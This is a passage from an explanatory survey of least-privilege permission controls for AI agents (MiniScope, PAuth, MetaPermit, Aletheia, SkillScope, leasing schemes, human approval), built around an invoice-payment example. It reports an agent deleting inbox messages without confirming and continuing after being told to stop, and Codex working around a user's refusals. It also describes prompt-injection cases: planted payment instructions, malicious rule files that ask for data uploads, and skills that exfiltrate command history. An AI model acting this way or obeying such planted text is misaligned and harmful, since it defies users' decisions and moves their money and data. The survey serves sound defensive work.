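Write *c*(*s*) for the cost of scope *s*, and *S*(*i*) for the set of scopes that allow planned call *i*. Let *x*(*s*) be 1 if the grant includes scope *s* and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises

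Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *c*(*s*) *x*(*s*)

subject to the condition that, for every planned call *i*,

Σ<sub>*s* ∈ *S*(*i*)</sub> *x*(*s*) ≥ 1.

The first expression is the total cost of the grant. The condition requires every call to have at least one chosen scope that allows it. This is an integer program because a grant either includes a scope or leaves it out.

Suppose the plan for the invoice task has three calls, which open the invoice, open the purchase order and make the payment. Suppose also that the services offer four scopes, with these invented costs:

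| Scope | Cost | Opens the invoice | Opens the purchase order | Makes the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Read files | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| View documents | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make payments | 2 | No | No | Yes |

The solver minimises 5*x*(mail) + 4*x*(files) + 6*x*(documents) + 2*x*(payments), subject to

*x*(mail) + *x*(documents) ≥ 1,
*x*(files) + *x*(documents) ≥ 1,
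*x*(payments) ≥ 1.

The grant must include "Make payments", because no other scope allows the payment. The other two calls need either "View documents", at a cost of 6, or both "Read mail" and "Read files", at a combined cost of 9. The lowest-cost grant is therefore "View documents" and "Make payments", which total 8. Choosing the lowest-cost scope for each call separately would give "Read mail", "Read files" and "Make payments", which total 11. With other costs, two grants could tie for the lowest total.

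The example also shows a weakness in counting operations, because "make payments" permits the fewest operations but is the most dangerous scope. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure, but they do not propose one. The solver also does not limit the arguments of a call, so this grant would allow a payment of £18,400 to a stranger. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within an approved scope, and suggest that developers could add narrower limits, though users would then have to answer more questions.

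Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five models by giving each model the plan and the list of scopes and asking for the smallest sufficient set. The three proprietary models found it in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%. When the proprietary models were wrong, they usually granted too much. Unsurprisingly, the solver was better at this calculation, but the test took the plan as given, so it does not show whether the plan suited the request.

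Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to audit connectors that ChatGPT and Claude use to reach services such as Gmail. They found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough.

MiniScope treats the agent as untrusted but relies on its plan. If an email causes the agent to add a deletion to the plan, the solver will find the narrowest scope that allows deletion. MiniScope then prompts the user for confirmation, and the user has to notice that replying to a message should not require permission to delete mail. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits.

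### Authorising specific operations

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that scopes, however narrow, are the wrong way to limit an agent to its task. A scope controls a kind of operation, such as making transfers, but not the payee or the amount. Services could not publish a scope for every combination of payee and amount, and some amounts are unknown until the agent starts work, as when a user asks it to pay a quarter of a bank balance. Their design, PAuth, treats the user's request as authorisation for exactly the operations needed to carry it out.

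The user signs the text of the request, and PAuth sends it to every service involved. A model at each service translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. The model receives only the request and the tool descriptions, so text the agent reads later cannot affect the translation. Ordinary code then extracts from this program the calls that the service should expect, with their arguments and any conditions.

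In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase works out that it should expect a transfer of a quarter of the balance Citi reports to the Citi account. When the agent asks for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a signature and a record of how it produced the figure. The agent passes this to Chase with the transfer. Chase checks the signature and the condition, divides $1,200 by four and accepts a transfer of $300. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent cannot invent a different balance, because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

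Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an argument, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. They named this benchmark AuthBench, a name it shares with an unrelated benchmark. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. Without asking the user anything, it let 71 of the tasks run as originally worded, and all 100 after the researchers filled in missing details. For instance, one task told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack, and the revised version named the channels.

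These scores are limited evidence. Sharma and colleagues describe the tasks as favourable, since most were clear and self-contained, and harder ones would make a mistranslation more likely. They argue that a mistranslation would usually lead to an unnecessary question to the user, because a wrong program is unlikely to match a harmful call by accident. "Stopped" also means that PAuth asked the user, who might still approve the call.

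PAuth would handle the invoice payment well if Acme's account number came from a structured field in the company's supplier records, signed by the service that keeps them. If a model had to extract the number from the invoice, PAuth would have no expected value to compare it with and would prompt the user. A practical drawback is that every participating service must run a model, or have a trusted proxy do so, and receive the full text of the request.

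### Fixed questions about each call

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) decides permissions for each call instead of setting a grant at the start. A model answers five questions about the call, each with two to four possible answers: whether the user wants an action at all, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the call's arguments. Fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict, and the call is refused if no rule covers the combination.

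In one example, Alice asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500, and her transaction history contains a note with an instruction to pay Eve. The payment tool serves Alice's goal, but her request gives no reason to pay Eve, so the rules block the call. The agent receives the reason for the block and can pay Bob instead. The same rules would cover a refund to anyone else, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each payee.

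Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two open models. With Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 26.49% to zero, and task completion under attack fell from 62% to 50%. With MiniMax-M2.7, attack success fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and task completion under attack fell from 63% to 54%. The researchers checked the six attacks that the benchmark still counted as successful and found that none had led to a harmful call.

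The weak point is that the model sees earlier tool results when it answers. Ma and colleagues say that this text cannot affect the first two answers because they depend only on the user's request, but one of their tests casts doubt on this. They gave the model 95 harmful calls with text designed to sway its answers. The answer about whether the user wanted an action became more permissive in 2.1% of cases, and the answer about clarity in 1.1%. The injected text may have influenced these two answers because the model gives all five together, but changes this small could also be due to chance. The answer about risk changed more often, in 16.8% of cases. None of the 95 calls got through, because the answers about the tool and its arguments still blocked them.

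MetaPermit's verdicts also varied between runs. Ma and colleagues gave it 50 queries 20 times each, and only 42% of the queries received the same verdict every time. A model that gave the verdict directly was consistent for 32%. MetaPermit's fixed rules always turn the same answers into the same verdict, but the answers can change when the same call is repeated.

### Predicting what a user would share

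A task may need information that the user would rather not give. Someone booking a flight might prefer to type in a departure city than let the agent take it from their phone's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, therefore tried to predict which data a user would agree to share. They asked 205 people what an imaginary assistant should share in scenarios on subjects such as health, finance and entertainment. Their predictor combines a language model, which uses the person's earlier choices, with a method that uses the choices of similar people.

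The predictor matched 85.1% of participants' choices. It was 66.9% accurate with no record of a person's earlier decisions, and a record of one to four earlier queries improved this by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when Wu and colleagues kept only the more confident predictions, which left the other choices undecided.

The predictor is 85.1% accurate, so it gets about one choice in seven wrong, which is a lot for an agent that shares data many times a day. It also learned from participants who often shared too much or too little for the task, so a predictor that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The controller could still ask users fewer questions if it relied only on confident predictions, and only for data that the task needed.

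### Incomplete plans and vague requests

All of these designs work best when the user's request specifies what to do. Many requests do not, as in Progent's example of an emailed to-do list. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that Conseca cannot predict the necessary actions for such a request, because the policy-writing model is not shown the email. The model must write either a narrow policy that may block the task or a broad one that may allow an attack. Conseca allowed the forwarding in the planted-email attack in only one task, and that task was of this kind.

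A controller can start with a narrow grant and add to it. When the agent revises its plan, MiniScope solves the covering problem again, with *x*(*s*) fixed at 1 for every scope the user has already granted. This keeps earlier approvals valid, but the final grant depends on the order in which the agent discovers its needs. Suppose the agent in the invoice task at first plans only to open the invoice. "Read mail" has the lowest weight of the scopes that allow this, at 5. The agent then finds that it also needs the purchase order. Since it already has "Read mail", MiniScope adds "Read files", with a weight of 4, rather than "View documents", with a weight of 6. The payment scope brings the total to 11. If the agent had submitted the full plan at the start, the total would have been 8, and the user would have answered one permission request instead of three.

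A more serious problem with additions is that the agent proposes them after reading untrusted text. MiniScope's solver, like Progent's, cannot distinguish a new call prompted by the task from one prompted by an attacker, so with MiniScope the user has to decide. PAuth makes the user's decision easier, since approving one transfer to a named account requires less guesswork than approving a scope. It also lets the agent look up missing details first and submit a fuller request, with the additions highlighted, for the user to sign. That can replace several questions with one, but if someone has tampered with the document the details came from, the only check on those details is the user's reading of the request.

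MetaPermit needs no plan, because it judges each call as it comes, but it can still stop agents from completing tasks that develop along the way. Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are useful. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit cut completion under attack from 45% to 9% on the shopping tasks and from 69% to 19% on the GitHub tasks. The losses on AgentDojo's more predictable tasks were smaller, and in two of its four settings the agent completed more tasks with MetaPermit than without it.

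## Removing permissions the task does not need

An inferred grant can be too broad and too narrow at once, as Noyan's was for office requests. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, found the same fault in frontier models. They built AuthBench (not PAuth's benchmark of the same name), a set of 120 tasks that an agent carries out with terminal commands. The model under test receives the instruction and the state of the machine, and writes a policy for which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the list of permissions each task needs, and test programs check whether the task succeeds under the policy and whether an attack does.

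The models often left out permissions the task required while granting access to files that were sensitive or never used. Telling a model to be more cautious is therefore a poor remedy, because it may drop more of the necessary permissions and still keep some unnecessary ones. Longer reasoning did not help either, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Some models settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on policies too strict for the task to be completed.

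Suppose a user asks an agent to run a project's tests and fix whatever fails. The agent clearly needs to read the tests and edit the source code. It also needs to run the language's interpreter, read a settings file and write to a temporary folder, but a model setting the agent's permissions can easily leave these out because the request doesn't mention them. The same model might let the agent read the user's whole home folder, including passwords, as a precaution.

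### Simulating the task, then auditing the grant

Yan and colleagues criticize writing the policy in one go, because the model must find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one at the same time. They split the work into two stages. The first simulates the task from start to finish and grants access to whatever the simulated steps would use. This stage is meant to miss nothing, so the grant tends to be broad. The second stage checks whether the task justifies each entry in the grant and whether the entry exposes anything sensitive.

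In the example, the simulation reaches the command that runs the tests, so it includes the interpreter, the settings file and the temporary folder. The audit keeps access to these because a step uses each of them. It removes read access to the home folder because no step needs the whole folder and it contains passwords.

The two stages reduced attack success for every model tested. They also raised success on AuthBench's sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models whose policies had been too tight, which had the most to recover from a simulation. The labels are also open to some dispute. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) quotes Yan and colleagues as accepting that the instruction alone does not determine which permissions are enough, because agents can reach the same result in different ways.

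### Running the task without a permission

An audit of this kind produces an opinion about what the task needs, whereas *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Progent) tests this by experiment. It studies the instruction files that coding agents read in a software project, such as AGENTS.md, and calls them rules. These files normally explain how to build and test the project, but an attacker who can edit one may use it to ask for access unrelated to the developer's request.

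A model translates the rule file into a list of permissions, each pairing an operation with a resource. Aletheia builds a sandbox that allows all of them, runs the agent on a task, and applies functional tests to the resulting program. It then restores the project to its original state, rebuilds the sandbox without one of the permissions, and runs the same task again with the same rule file. It repeats this for each permission, removing only that one from the full list.

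In the researchers' example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server. When the sandbox blocks the connection, the agent can still rename the function, and the code passes its tests. The task does not need the connection, so Aletheia marks the rule file as suspicious.

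Write *A*(*C*) for the operations that the full configuration *C* allows, and *C*<sup>−*p*</sup> for the configuration without permission *p*. Let *Y* and *Y*<sup>−*p*</sup> be the programs that the agent produces under each. Aletheia's criterion is

Unnecessary(*p*) ⇔ Pass(*Y*) ∧ Pass(*Y*<sup>−*p*</sup>) ∧ *A*(*C*<sup>−*p*</sup>) ⊊ *A*(*C*).

The last condition is that removing an entry must reduce what the agent can access. If the list includes both a file and the folder that contains it, deleting the file's entry changes nothing, because the agent can still read the file through the folder. A successful run would then not show whether the task needed the file. Aletheia also identifies what each operation depends on, so deleting one script's permission does not remove an interpreter that another script still uses.

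Aletheia flagged all 314 attack rules and 3 of the 85 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. A complete test of a benign rule took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test used only one task (renaming a function), one agent model (GPT-5.5) and one collection of attack rules. Renaming a function needs very little access, so any unrelated request is easy to spot once the translation has captured it. Aletheia would also miss the misuse of permissions that the agent holds for ordinary work, because those stay in place in every run. The choice of task may also explain the three false positives, since a benign rule about publishing software may well request access that renaming a function doesn't need. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers should test rules on the tasks the rules were written for, and they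 do not treat unnecessary access as proof of malice.

The result also depends on what the tests cover. Suppose the test for the invoice task checked only that Acme received £1,840. An agent without access to the purchase orders could pass by paying the invoice without comparing the totals, and the experiment would wrongly mark that access as unnecessary. The test needs a second case, in which the totals differ and the correct result is no payment.

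### Why separate removals cannot be combined

Removing every permission that such a test finds unnecessary can break the task. The four scopes from the MiniScope example, with calendar access added, show why. The agent starts with all five permissions, and each row removes one.

| Permission removed | Can the agent finish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | "View documents" opens the invoice |
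| Read files | Yes | "View documents" opens the purchase order |
| View documents | Yes | "Read mail" and "Read files" open one each |
| Read calendar | Yes | No step uses the calendar |
| Make payments | No | No other permission allows the payment |

Each of the four permissions looks unnecessary on its own, but if all four are removed, the agent can still make a payment and has no invoice or purchase order to check it against. Shi and colleagues give the same warning about two editing tools that can each rename a function, where either tool can be removed but not both. They claim only to find permissions that are individually unnecessary.

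The verdict that the task needs "Make payments" still holds after other permissions are removed, provided that an extra permission never makes a task impossible. If the agent cannot finish without "Make payments" when it has everything else, it cannot finish without it under any smaller grant. A verdict of "unnecessary" holds only while the rest of the grant stays the same.

### Removing permissions in sequence

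The solution is to test each removal on the permissions that remain after the earlier removals. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> be the permissions and *G*<sub>0</sub> the full grant, after a run has confirmed that it is sufficient. At step *i*, the agent runs the task with *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub> minus *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. If it finishes, that smaller grant becomes *G*<sub>*i*</sub>. If it fails, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is restored and *G*<sub>*i*</sub> = *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub>.

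The final grant, *G*<sub>*n*</sub>, is sufficient because the procedure accepts a removal only after a successful run. If each run correctly shows whether its grant is sufficient, removing any other permission would make *G*<sub>*n*</sub> insufficient. When the procedure kept a permission *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, it did so because the agent failed with *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub> minus *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. Every permission in *G*<sub>*n*</sub> is also in *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, so *G*<sub>*n*</sub> minus *p*<sub>*i*</sub> contains nothing the agent lacked in that failed run. By the assumption about extra permissions, the agent would fail again.

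This takes *n* + 1 runs, as many as Aletheia's separate tests, but the runs must happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Trying every combination would take 2<sup>*n*</sup> runs, which for 20 permissions is over a million instead of 21. When the task does not need most of the granted permissions, removing several at once can reduce the number of runs further, since one successful run shows that the whole group is unnecessary.

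The result depends on the order in which the procedure tests permissions. If it tests "View documents" first, it removes that permission and then has to keep "Read mail" and "Read files". If it tests those two first, it removes both and keeps "View documents". Under MiniScope's invented weights, the first order ends with a grant of total weight 11 and the second with one of 8. Both grants are sufficient, and neither would be if it lost a permission. A task may have several such grants, and these two correspond to different plans for finding the documents. Zhou and Zhang point out that a plan may need every one of its permissions even though another plan discloses less, so trimming one plan's permissions cannot replace comparing the plans. The controller should first test the permissions that are most important to remove.

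The order of testing matters even more when one permission includes another. Suppose the grant lists both "read all mail" and "read messages from Acme", and the task needs only the messages from Acme. Testing the narrow permission first removes it, because the broad one covers the same messages. The broad one then has to stay, and the agent keeps access to the whole mailbox. Testing the broad permission first removes that one instead, so the agent can read only the messages from Acme.

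Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent with every permission it needs finishes a task in only 80% of runs, the procedure will keep about a fifth of the unnecessary permissions because of failures unrelated to permissions. Allowing three attempts and accepting any success reduces that share to 0.2³, or 0.8%, if the attempts are independent.

However, allowing more attempts can hide the damage from removing a permission. Suppose the removal cuts the completion rate from 95% to 50% because the agent has to find a less obvious route. At least one of three attempts will still succeed 87.5% of the time, so the procedure will usually remove the permission and leave an agent that fails half its tasks. A careful test would compare completion rates, but distinguishing 95% from 80% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 75 runs with each grant, or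 over 800 runs for ten permissions.

Shi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by never treating a failed run as proof that a permission is necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. That is enough for flagging a suspicious file, but a controller that has to choose which permissions to grant must still decide what to do after a failure. Keeping the permission is safer for the task, though not for security. The controller also needs a safe place to run its tests. A software project is easy to restore after each run, but testing whether the agent needs the calendar to pay Acme could mean paying Acme six times, so those runs would have to use simulated mail, files and payments.

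### Testing actions across many tasks

Aletheia tried a single task, but a permission that one task does not need may be essential to another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates many tasks to examine skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. One published skill records periods of concentrated work and charts them. It also tells the agent to send a report to an outside Telegram recipient, along with details of the computer and its command history. A user who asks to see the last seven days needs only the chart.

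SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts as a graph, and uses a model to pick out those that may exceed the skill's stated purpose. For each one, it writes user requests that would lead the agent to that action. It runs every request twice, once with the skill unchanged and once with the action removed or disabled. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still gave the user what they asked for. SkillScope counts the action as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or the task did not need it. The authorisation check covers a case that Aletheia leaves out, where an action helps to complete the task but the user never agreed to it.

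On 200 skills the researchers had labelled by hand, SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53%. The score combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of over-privileged skills it found. Among 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces, it confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or nearly one in ten. These include careless designs as well as malicious ones. A model makes these judgements by reading each pair of runs. Aletheia uses functional tests instead, but few everyday requests come with them.

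Wu and colleagues put a condition in front of each over-privileged action they find, such as sending the report only when the user asks for it. They keep the actions because other requests may need them. The conditions made over-privileged actions run 88.56% less often, and every legitimate task in the evaluation still succeeded. However, the conditions are sentences in the skill's instructions and rely on the agent's own model to evaluate them, so they offer weaker protection than a rule that the harness enforces.

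### Shrinking the grant while the agent works

A grant that fits the whole task is too broad for most of its steps. The agent in the invoice task does not need the payment tool while it searches the mail, which is when it reads text from outsiders. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) stresses that the effect of a command or tool call depends on its arguments and the state of the system at that moment. A grant fixed in advance therefore has to allow for situations that may never arise.

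AgenTRIM limits which tools the agent can see at each step, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). For the invoice, this kind of filtering would show the agent the mail tool first, then the file tool, and the payment tool only at the end. If Acme's message contained an instruction to pay a new account, the agent would read it when it had no way to pay anyone.

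The filter needs a rule for deciding which tools a step requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) builds on a method that shows only the tools needed to move from the current state towards the goal. The paper's version also gives each tool a risk label and hides a risky tool, even a useful one, until there is trusted evidence of authorisation. In the invoice task, that evidence could be the user's request together with the account number in the supplier records. A setting controls how heavily the filter penalises risk, and so how much task success is traded for safety.

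Hiding a tool does not stop an agent from calling it if the harness still accepts the call. Refusing the calls but leaving the permission visible can also do harm, because the model may keep making plans that rely on it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) therefore combines hiding and refusal in PORTICO, a permission controller for coding agents. In its example, an agent changing a programming interface briefly needs access to the serialisation code, which converts data into a form that programs can store or send. A fixed list of allowed files might leave that code open for the whole run. PORTICO grants access for the one subgoal that needs it. When the subgoal closes, PORTICO removes the permission from the options the agent sees and rejects any later attempt to use it.

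*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a scheme called elastic least privilege, in which an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can lease others within limits its owner set beforehand. Each lease draws on a budget that refills slowly, and ends when its time runs out or the agent gives the permission back. If the budget reaches zero, the software that issues credentials withdraws every leased permission.

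The price depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close they bring the agent to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is reading untrusted text, having access to sensitive data, and being able to send data out or change something, all within one session. Write *w* for the power of a permission, which in the proposal's illustration is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Let φ be the share of the forbidden combination that the session already contains. The cost per minute is

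ρ = (1 / (1 − φ)) × Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *h*<sub>*g*</sub> *w*<sub>*g*</sub>,

where the sum runs over the current leases *g*, and *h*<sub>*g*</sub> starts at 1 and rises when the agent has recently made many requests. With one of the three elements present, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, it is 3. No budget can buy the third, because the issuer refuses the request outright. The session keeps an element even after the lease behind it ends, since the agent may remember what it read.

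In the researchers' example, an agent has to repair a public software project and has already read comments from strangers. Leasing read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a way to send data out, so both together would cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent first leases only read access, for six minutes, which costs 9 units. It then adds write access for six minutes and returns both permissions. Its earlier request raises the combined rate to 14 units a minute, so this second stage costs 84 units and the whole repair costs 93. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and left the agent able to write for more than three times as long.

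The budget also sets a hard limit on the permissions an agent can hold, whatever its model does. In the example, the budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent can use no more than 900 in an hour unless the owner approves extra. That is enough for at most 15 read permissions or five write permissions held for the full hour. Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an agent that follows a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The budget stops the agent after it has had access to eight private projects, for between 11 and 18 minutes each, and the ban on the forbidden combination of permissions prevents it from publishing the code.

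The researchers chose the simulation's parameters to show how the scheme behaves, and they do not present the results as an empirical test. Nobody yet knows whether seeing the prices would lead an agent to choose cheaper permissions. The hard limit works either way, but only if the agent cannot act without going through the issuer. A forgotten key inside one tool would defeat it. A time limit also gives little protection against an action that takes a second. Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning permissions whose misuse nobody could undo, or requiring approval for each use. Bank transfers are a good candidate for approval.

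Leases do not change the baseline, where unused permissions tend to accumulate. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that the cloud accounts it analyzed used only 1% of their permissions. Under their scheme, the logs are reviewed regularly, and the owner receives a proposal to remove any baseline permission the agent has not used within a set period. Some cloud services already make such proposals. If the agent keeps leasing the same permission, the owner receives a proposal to add it to the baseline.

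Using a log takes much less work than running repeated experiments, but a log records what the agent used, which may not be what its tasks needed. If an agent opens the calendar during every invoice task, calendar access will look necessary even if it isn't, while a permission used only to close the yearly accounts will look unnecessary for eleven months. The proposal leaves both decisions to the owner, who may know about the yearly accounts but will have more trouble noticing that the agent opens the calendar needlessly.

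### Contracting the invoice grant

Splitting the broad grant for the invoice task into separate operations gives each one its own reason to stay, shrink or go.

| Permission in the broad grant | After contraction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete mail | Removed | No step deletes anything |
| Send mail | Removed | The user asked for a payment, and did not ask for a message |
| Read all mail | Messages from Acme dated March or April | The user named the sender and the month, and a March invoice may arrive in April |
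| Edit files | Removed | Comparing two totals changes neither document |
| Read all files | The purchase-order folder | The task needs one purchase order, but the agent does not know which file it is in |
| Read the calendar | Removed | The permission is speculative, since the request does not depend on any date in the calendar |
| Pay anyone any amount | One payment of £1,840 to Acme's account on record | The user gave the payee and the amount, and the supplier records give the account |

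Removal tests on simulated services could find the four permissions that disappear. They could not narrow the other three by themselves, because they only delete entries from a list. To limit mail access to Acme by experiment, somebody would first have to replace "read all mail" with a separate permission for each sender, and each would need its own run. The narrow entries in the table come from the wording of the request, which requires no test runs. An audit like the one Yan and colleagues propose is better suited to narrowing permissions, since it involves checking for a reason behind each entry.

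The controller can also limit when the agent has the payment permission. It can withhold the permission until the agent has opened both documents, and withdraw it after one transfer. If the totals differ, the agent never receives the permission.

### The cost of false denials

Any of these cuts may be a mistake. The purchase order may be attached to an email from a colleague, or Acme may have changed banks for legitimate reasons. Let *d* be the chance that the task needs a permission, and *D* the cost of refusing it in that case. Let *m* be the chance that the agent misuses the permission, and *H* the resulting harm. Removing the permission is worthwhile when

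*m* × *H* > *d* × *D*.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but rough estimates help because the entries in the invoice grant differ so widely. Permission to pay strangers has a very large *H*, and a *d* close to zero because the user named the payee. The limit on senders is harder to judge, because other people's messages may be confidential but invoices quite often come from unexpected addresses. *D* depends on what happens after the refusal. It is a minute's interruption if the user is present and can add one sender to the grant, but it may be a morning of late payments if the agent is working through a hundred invoices overnight.

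A count of blocked actions does not show how many should have been allowed. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, which check an agent's actions before they run, by presenting the same operation with and without valid permission. Many of the blocks occurred because a review failed to produce a usable decision, not because the guardrail correctly denied the action. Such a guardrail would look strict in a test that contained only forbidden actions.

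*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on Boundary-Bench, a benchmark that runs the same terminal tasks under increasingly strict policies. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and the cost of the runs rose by up to 167.3%. The model that retained the largest share of its success rate also lost the most efficiency, so a controller that appears to cause few failures may still make the agent much less efficient.

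Some tasks are impossible under a policy because it forbids an action they require. To distinguish these from failures by the agent, the benchmark's developers replay a known solution under the strictest policy. If that solution no longer works, they try to write another that obeys the policy. A company could test a few ordinary tasks this way before tightening an agent's permissions. A task with no permitted solution would reveal a false denial before users encountered it.

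When the policy blocked the agents in these tests, they seldom stopped early. They usually continued until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. A false denial can therefore do more harm than interrupting the task. An agent that cannot open the purchase order might pay Acme without comparing the totals, so a controller that denies access to the file should also block the payment.

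## A person as the approver

Some decisions depend on wishes that the user never wrote down. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a ride to the airport. A grant inferred from the request would include the payment, because the task requires it, but the user might want to see the price first. In the invoice task, Acme may write to say that it has changed banks. A controller can detect that the new account number is missing from the supplier records, but the user can phone Acme to find out whether the change is genuine.

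The other argument for asking a person is that some effects are permanent. A user can move a misplaced calendar entry back hours later but may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

Approval protects the user only if software outside the model holds each action until the user approves it, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan cites an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop.

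### Holding and resuming a call

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, describes how this works. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only when the arguments meet some condition, such as a payment above a certain amount. When the model calls the tool, the harness checks for this mark before running anything. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided on it yet, the process is as follows:

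1. The harness records the proposed call and does not run it.
2. The run pauses, and the harness returns a list of pending calls along with the saved state of the run.
3. The application shows the reviewer each tool's name and arguments, and records whether the reviewer approves or rejects the call.
4. The harness reloads the state and continues the same run. It executes an approved call. For a rejected one, it sends the model a message saying so.

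The saved state is ordinary data, so the application can store it and shut down while the user is away. A payment the agent proposes on Friday night can wait until Monday for approval. The state may include whatever information the application gave the run, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it. Developers who update the agent in the meantime may need to keep the old version to finish the paused run.

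The pause has to come before any side effect, which is easy to get wrong. In LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, resuming a paused step runs its code again from the start. If that step emailed Acme before asking about the payment, it would send the email again after approval. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends automatic tests for this. One test checks that the run halts before any side effect and saves a valid state. Another resumes the run with a simulated approval and then with a simulated rejection, and checks that the agent behaves correctly after each. Song does not test this engineering method in a controlled experiment.

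A reviewer may also never answer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to refuse the action if the review times out, and to record the decision and the outcome. Refusing after a timeout also suits payments, since paying an invoice late usually costs less than an unwanted transfer.

Both answers need a clear scope. OpenAI's kit lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run, which is convenient for a tool that reads files. For the payment tool, this option would turn approval of a £1,840 payment to Acme into permission to pay anyone. Song argues that an approval should apply only to the specific item and scope shown on the screen.

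A refusal can be just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a software practitioner's account of refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The paper suggests separate options for refusing one action and for ruling out the whole approach. Trying another method is useful when it avoids the problem that led the user to refuse. But if the user has refused to pay a suspicious account, the controller should block every tool that could pay it.

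### Approval tiers

Most actions do not justify a pause. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Like the UT Austin slides, the paper sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage. If the categories are coarse, the gate holds safe actions unnecessarily, but very fine categories take a lot of work to maintain.

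Those slides increased the number of approvers as the stakes rose. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, instead changes how the approval reaches the user:

| Tier | What the agent may do | How a person takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Act freely | No approval | Read or draft a document |
| Soft approval | Propose the action | Confirms it in the agent's interface | Send an internal message |
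| Strong approval | Bring the task to the user's attention | Confirms it through a separate channel, with a separate proof of identity | Sign a contract |
| Excluded | Nothing, including ask | Does it by hand | Dismiss an employee |

For strong approval, the channel must be outside the agent's working environment, the agent must not be able to read from or write to it, and the user must authenticate separately. Otherwise a misled agent might approve its own action. The invoice payment needs strong approval, and a confirmation in the user's banking app would meet the conditions if the agent had no access to the phone.

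Mouzouni compared these conditions with the published designs of four business platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google. All four could involve a person, but none met all three conditions, because approval passed through the same session or conversation as the agent's work. Mouzouni's prototype passed all eight of its isolation tests. For example, the one-time approval code never appeared in any response the agent could read, and expired or reused codes did not work. The prototype used a simulated separate channel and synthetic company data.

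These tests show that the agent could not give the approval, but they don't show that a person would decide well. In another of Mouzouni's tests, permissions based on job roles blocked four of five attacks and the tiers blocked all five. The attack that the role-based permissions missed was an email containing confidential prices, sent from a role that was allowed to send email. The tiers stopped it by requiring strong approval, so in practice the protection would depend on the reviewer noticing the prices.

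### The screen for the £1,840 payment

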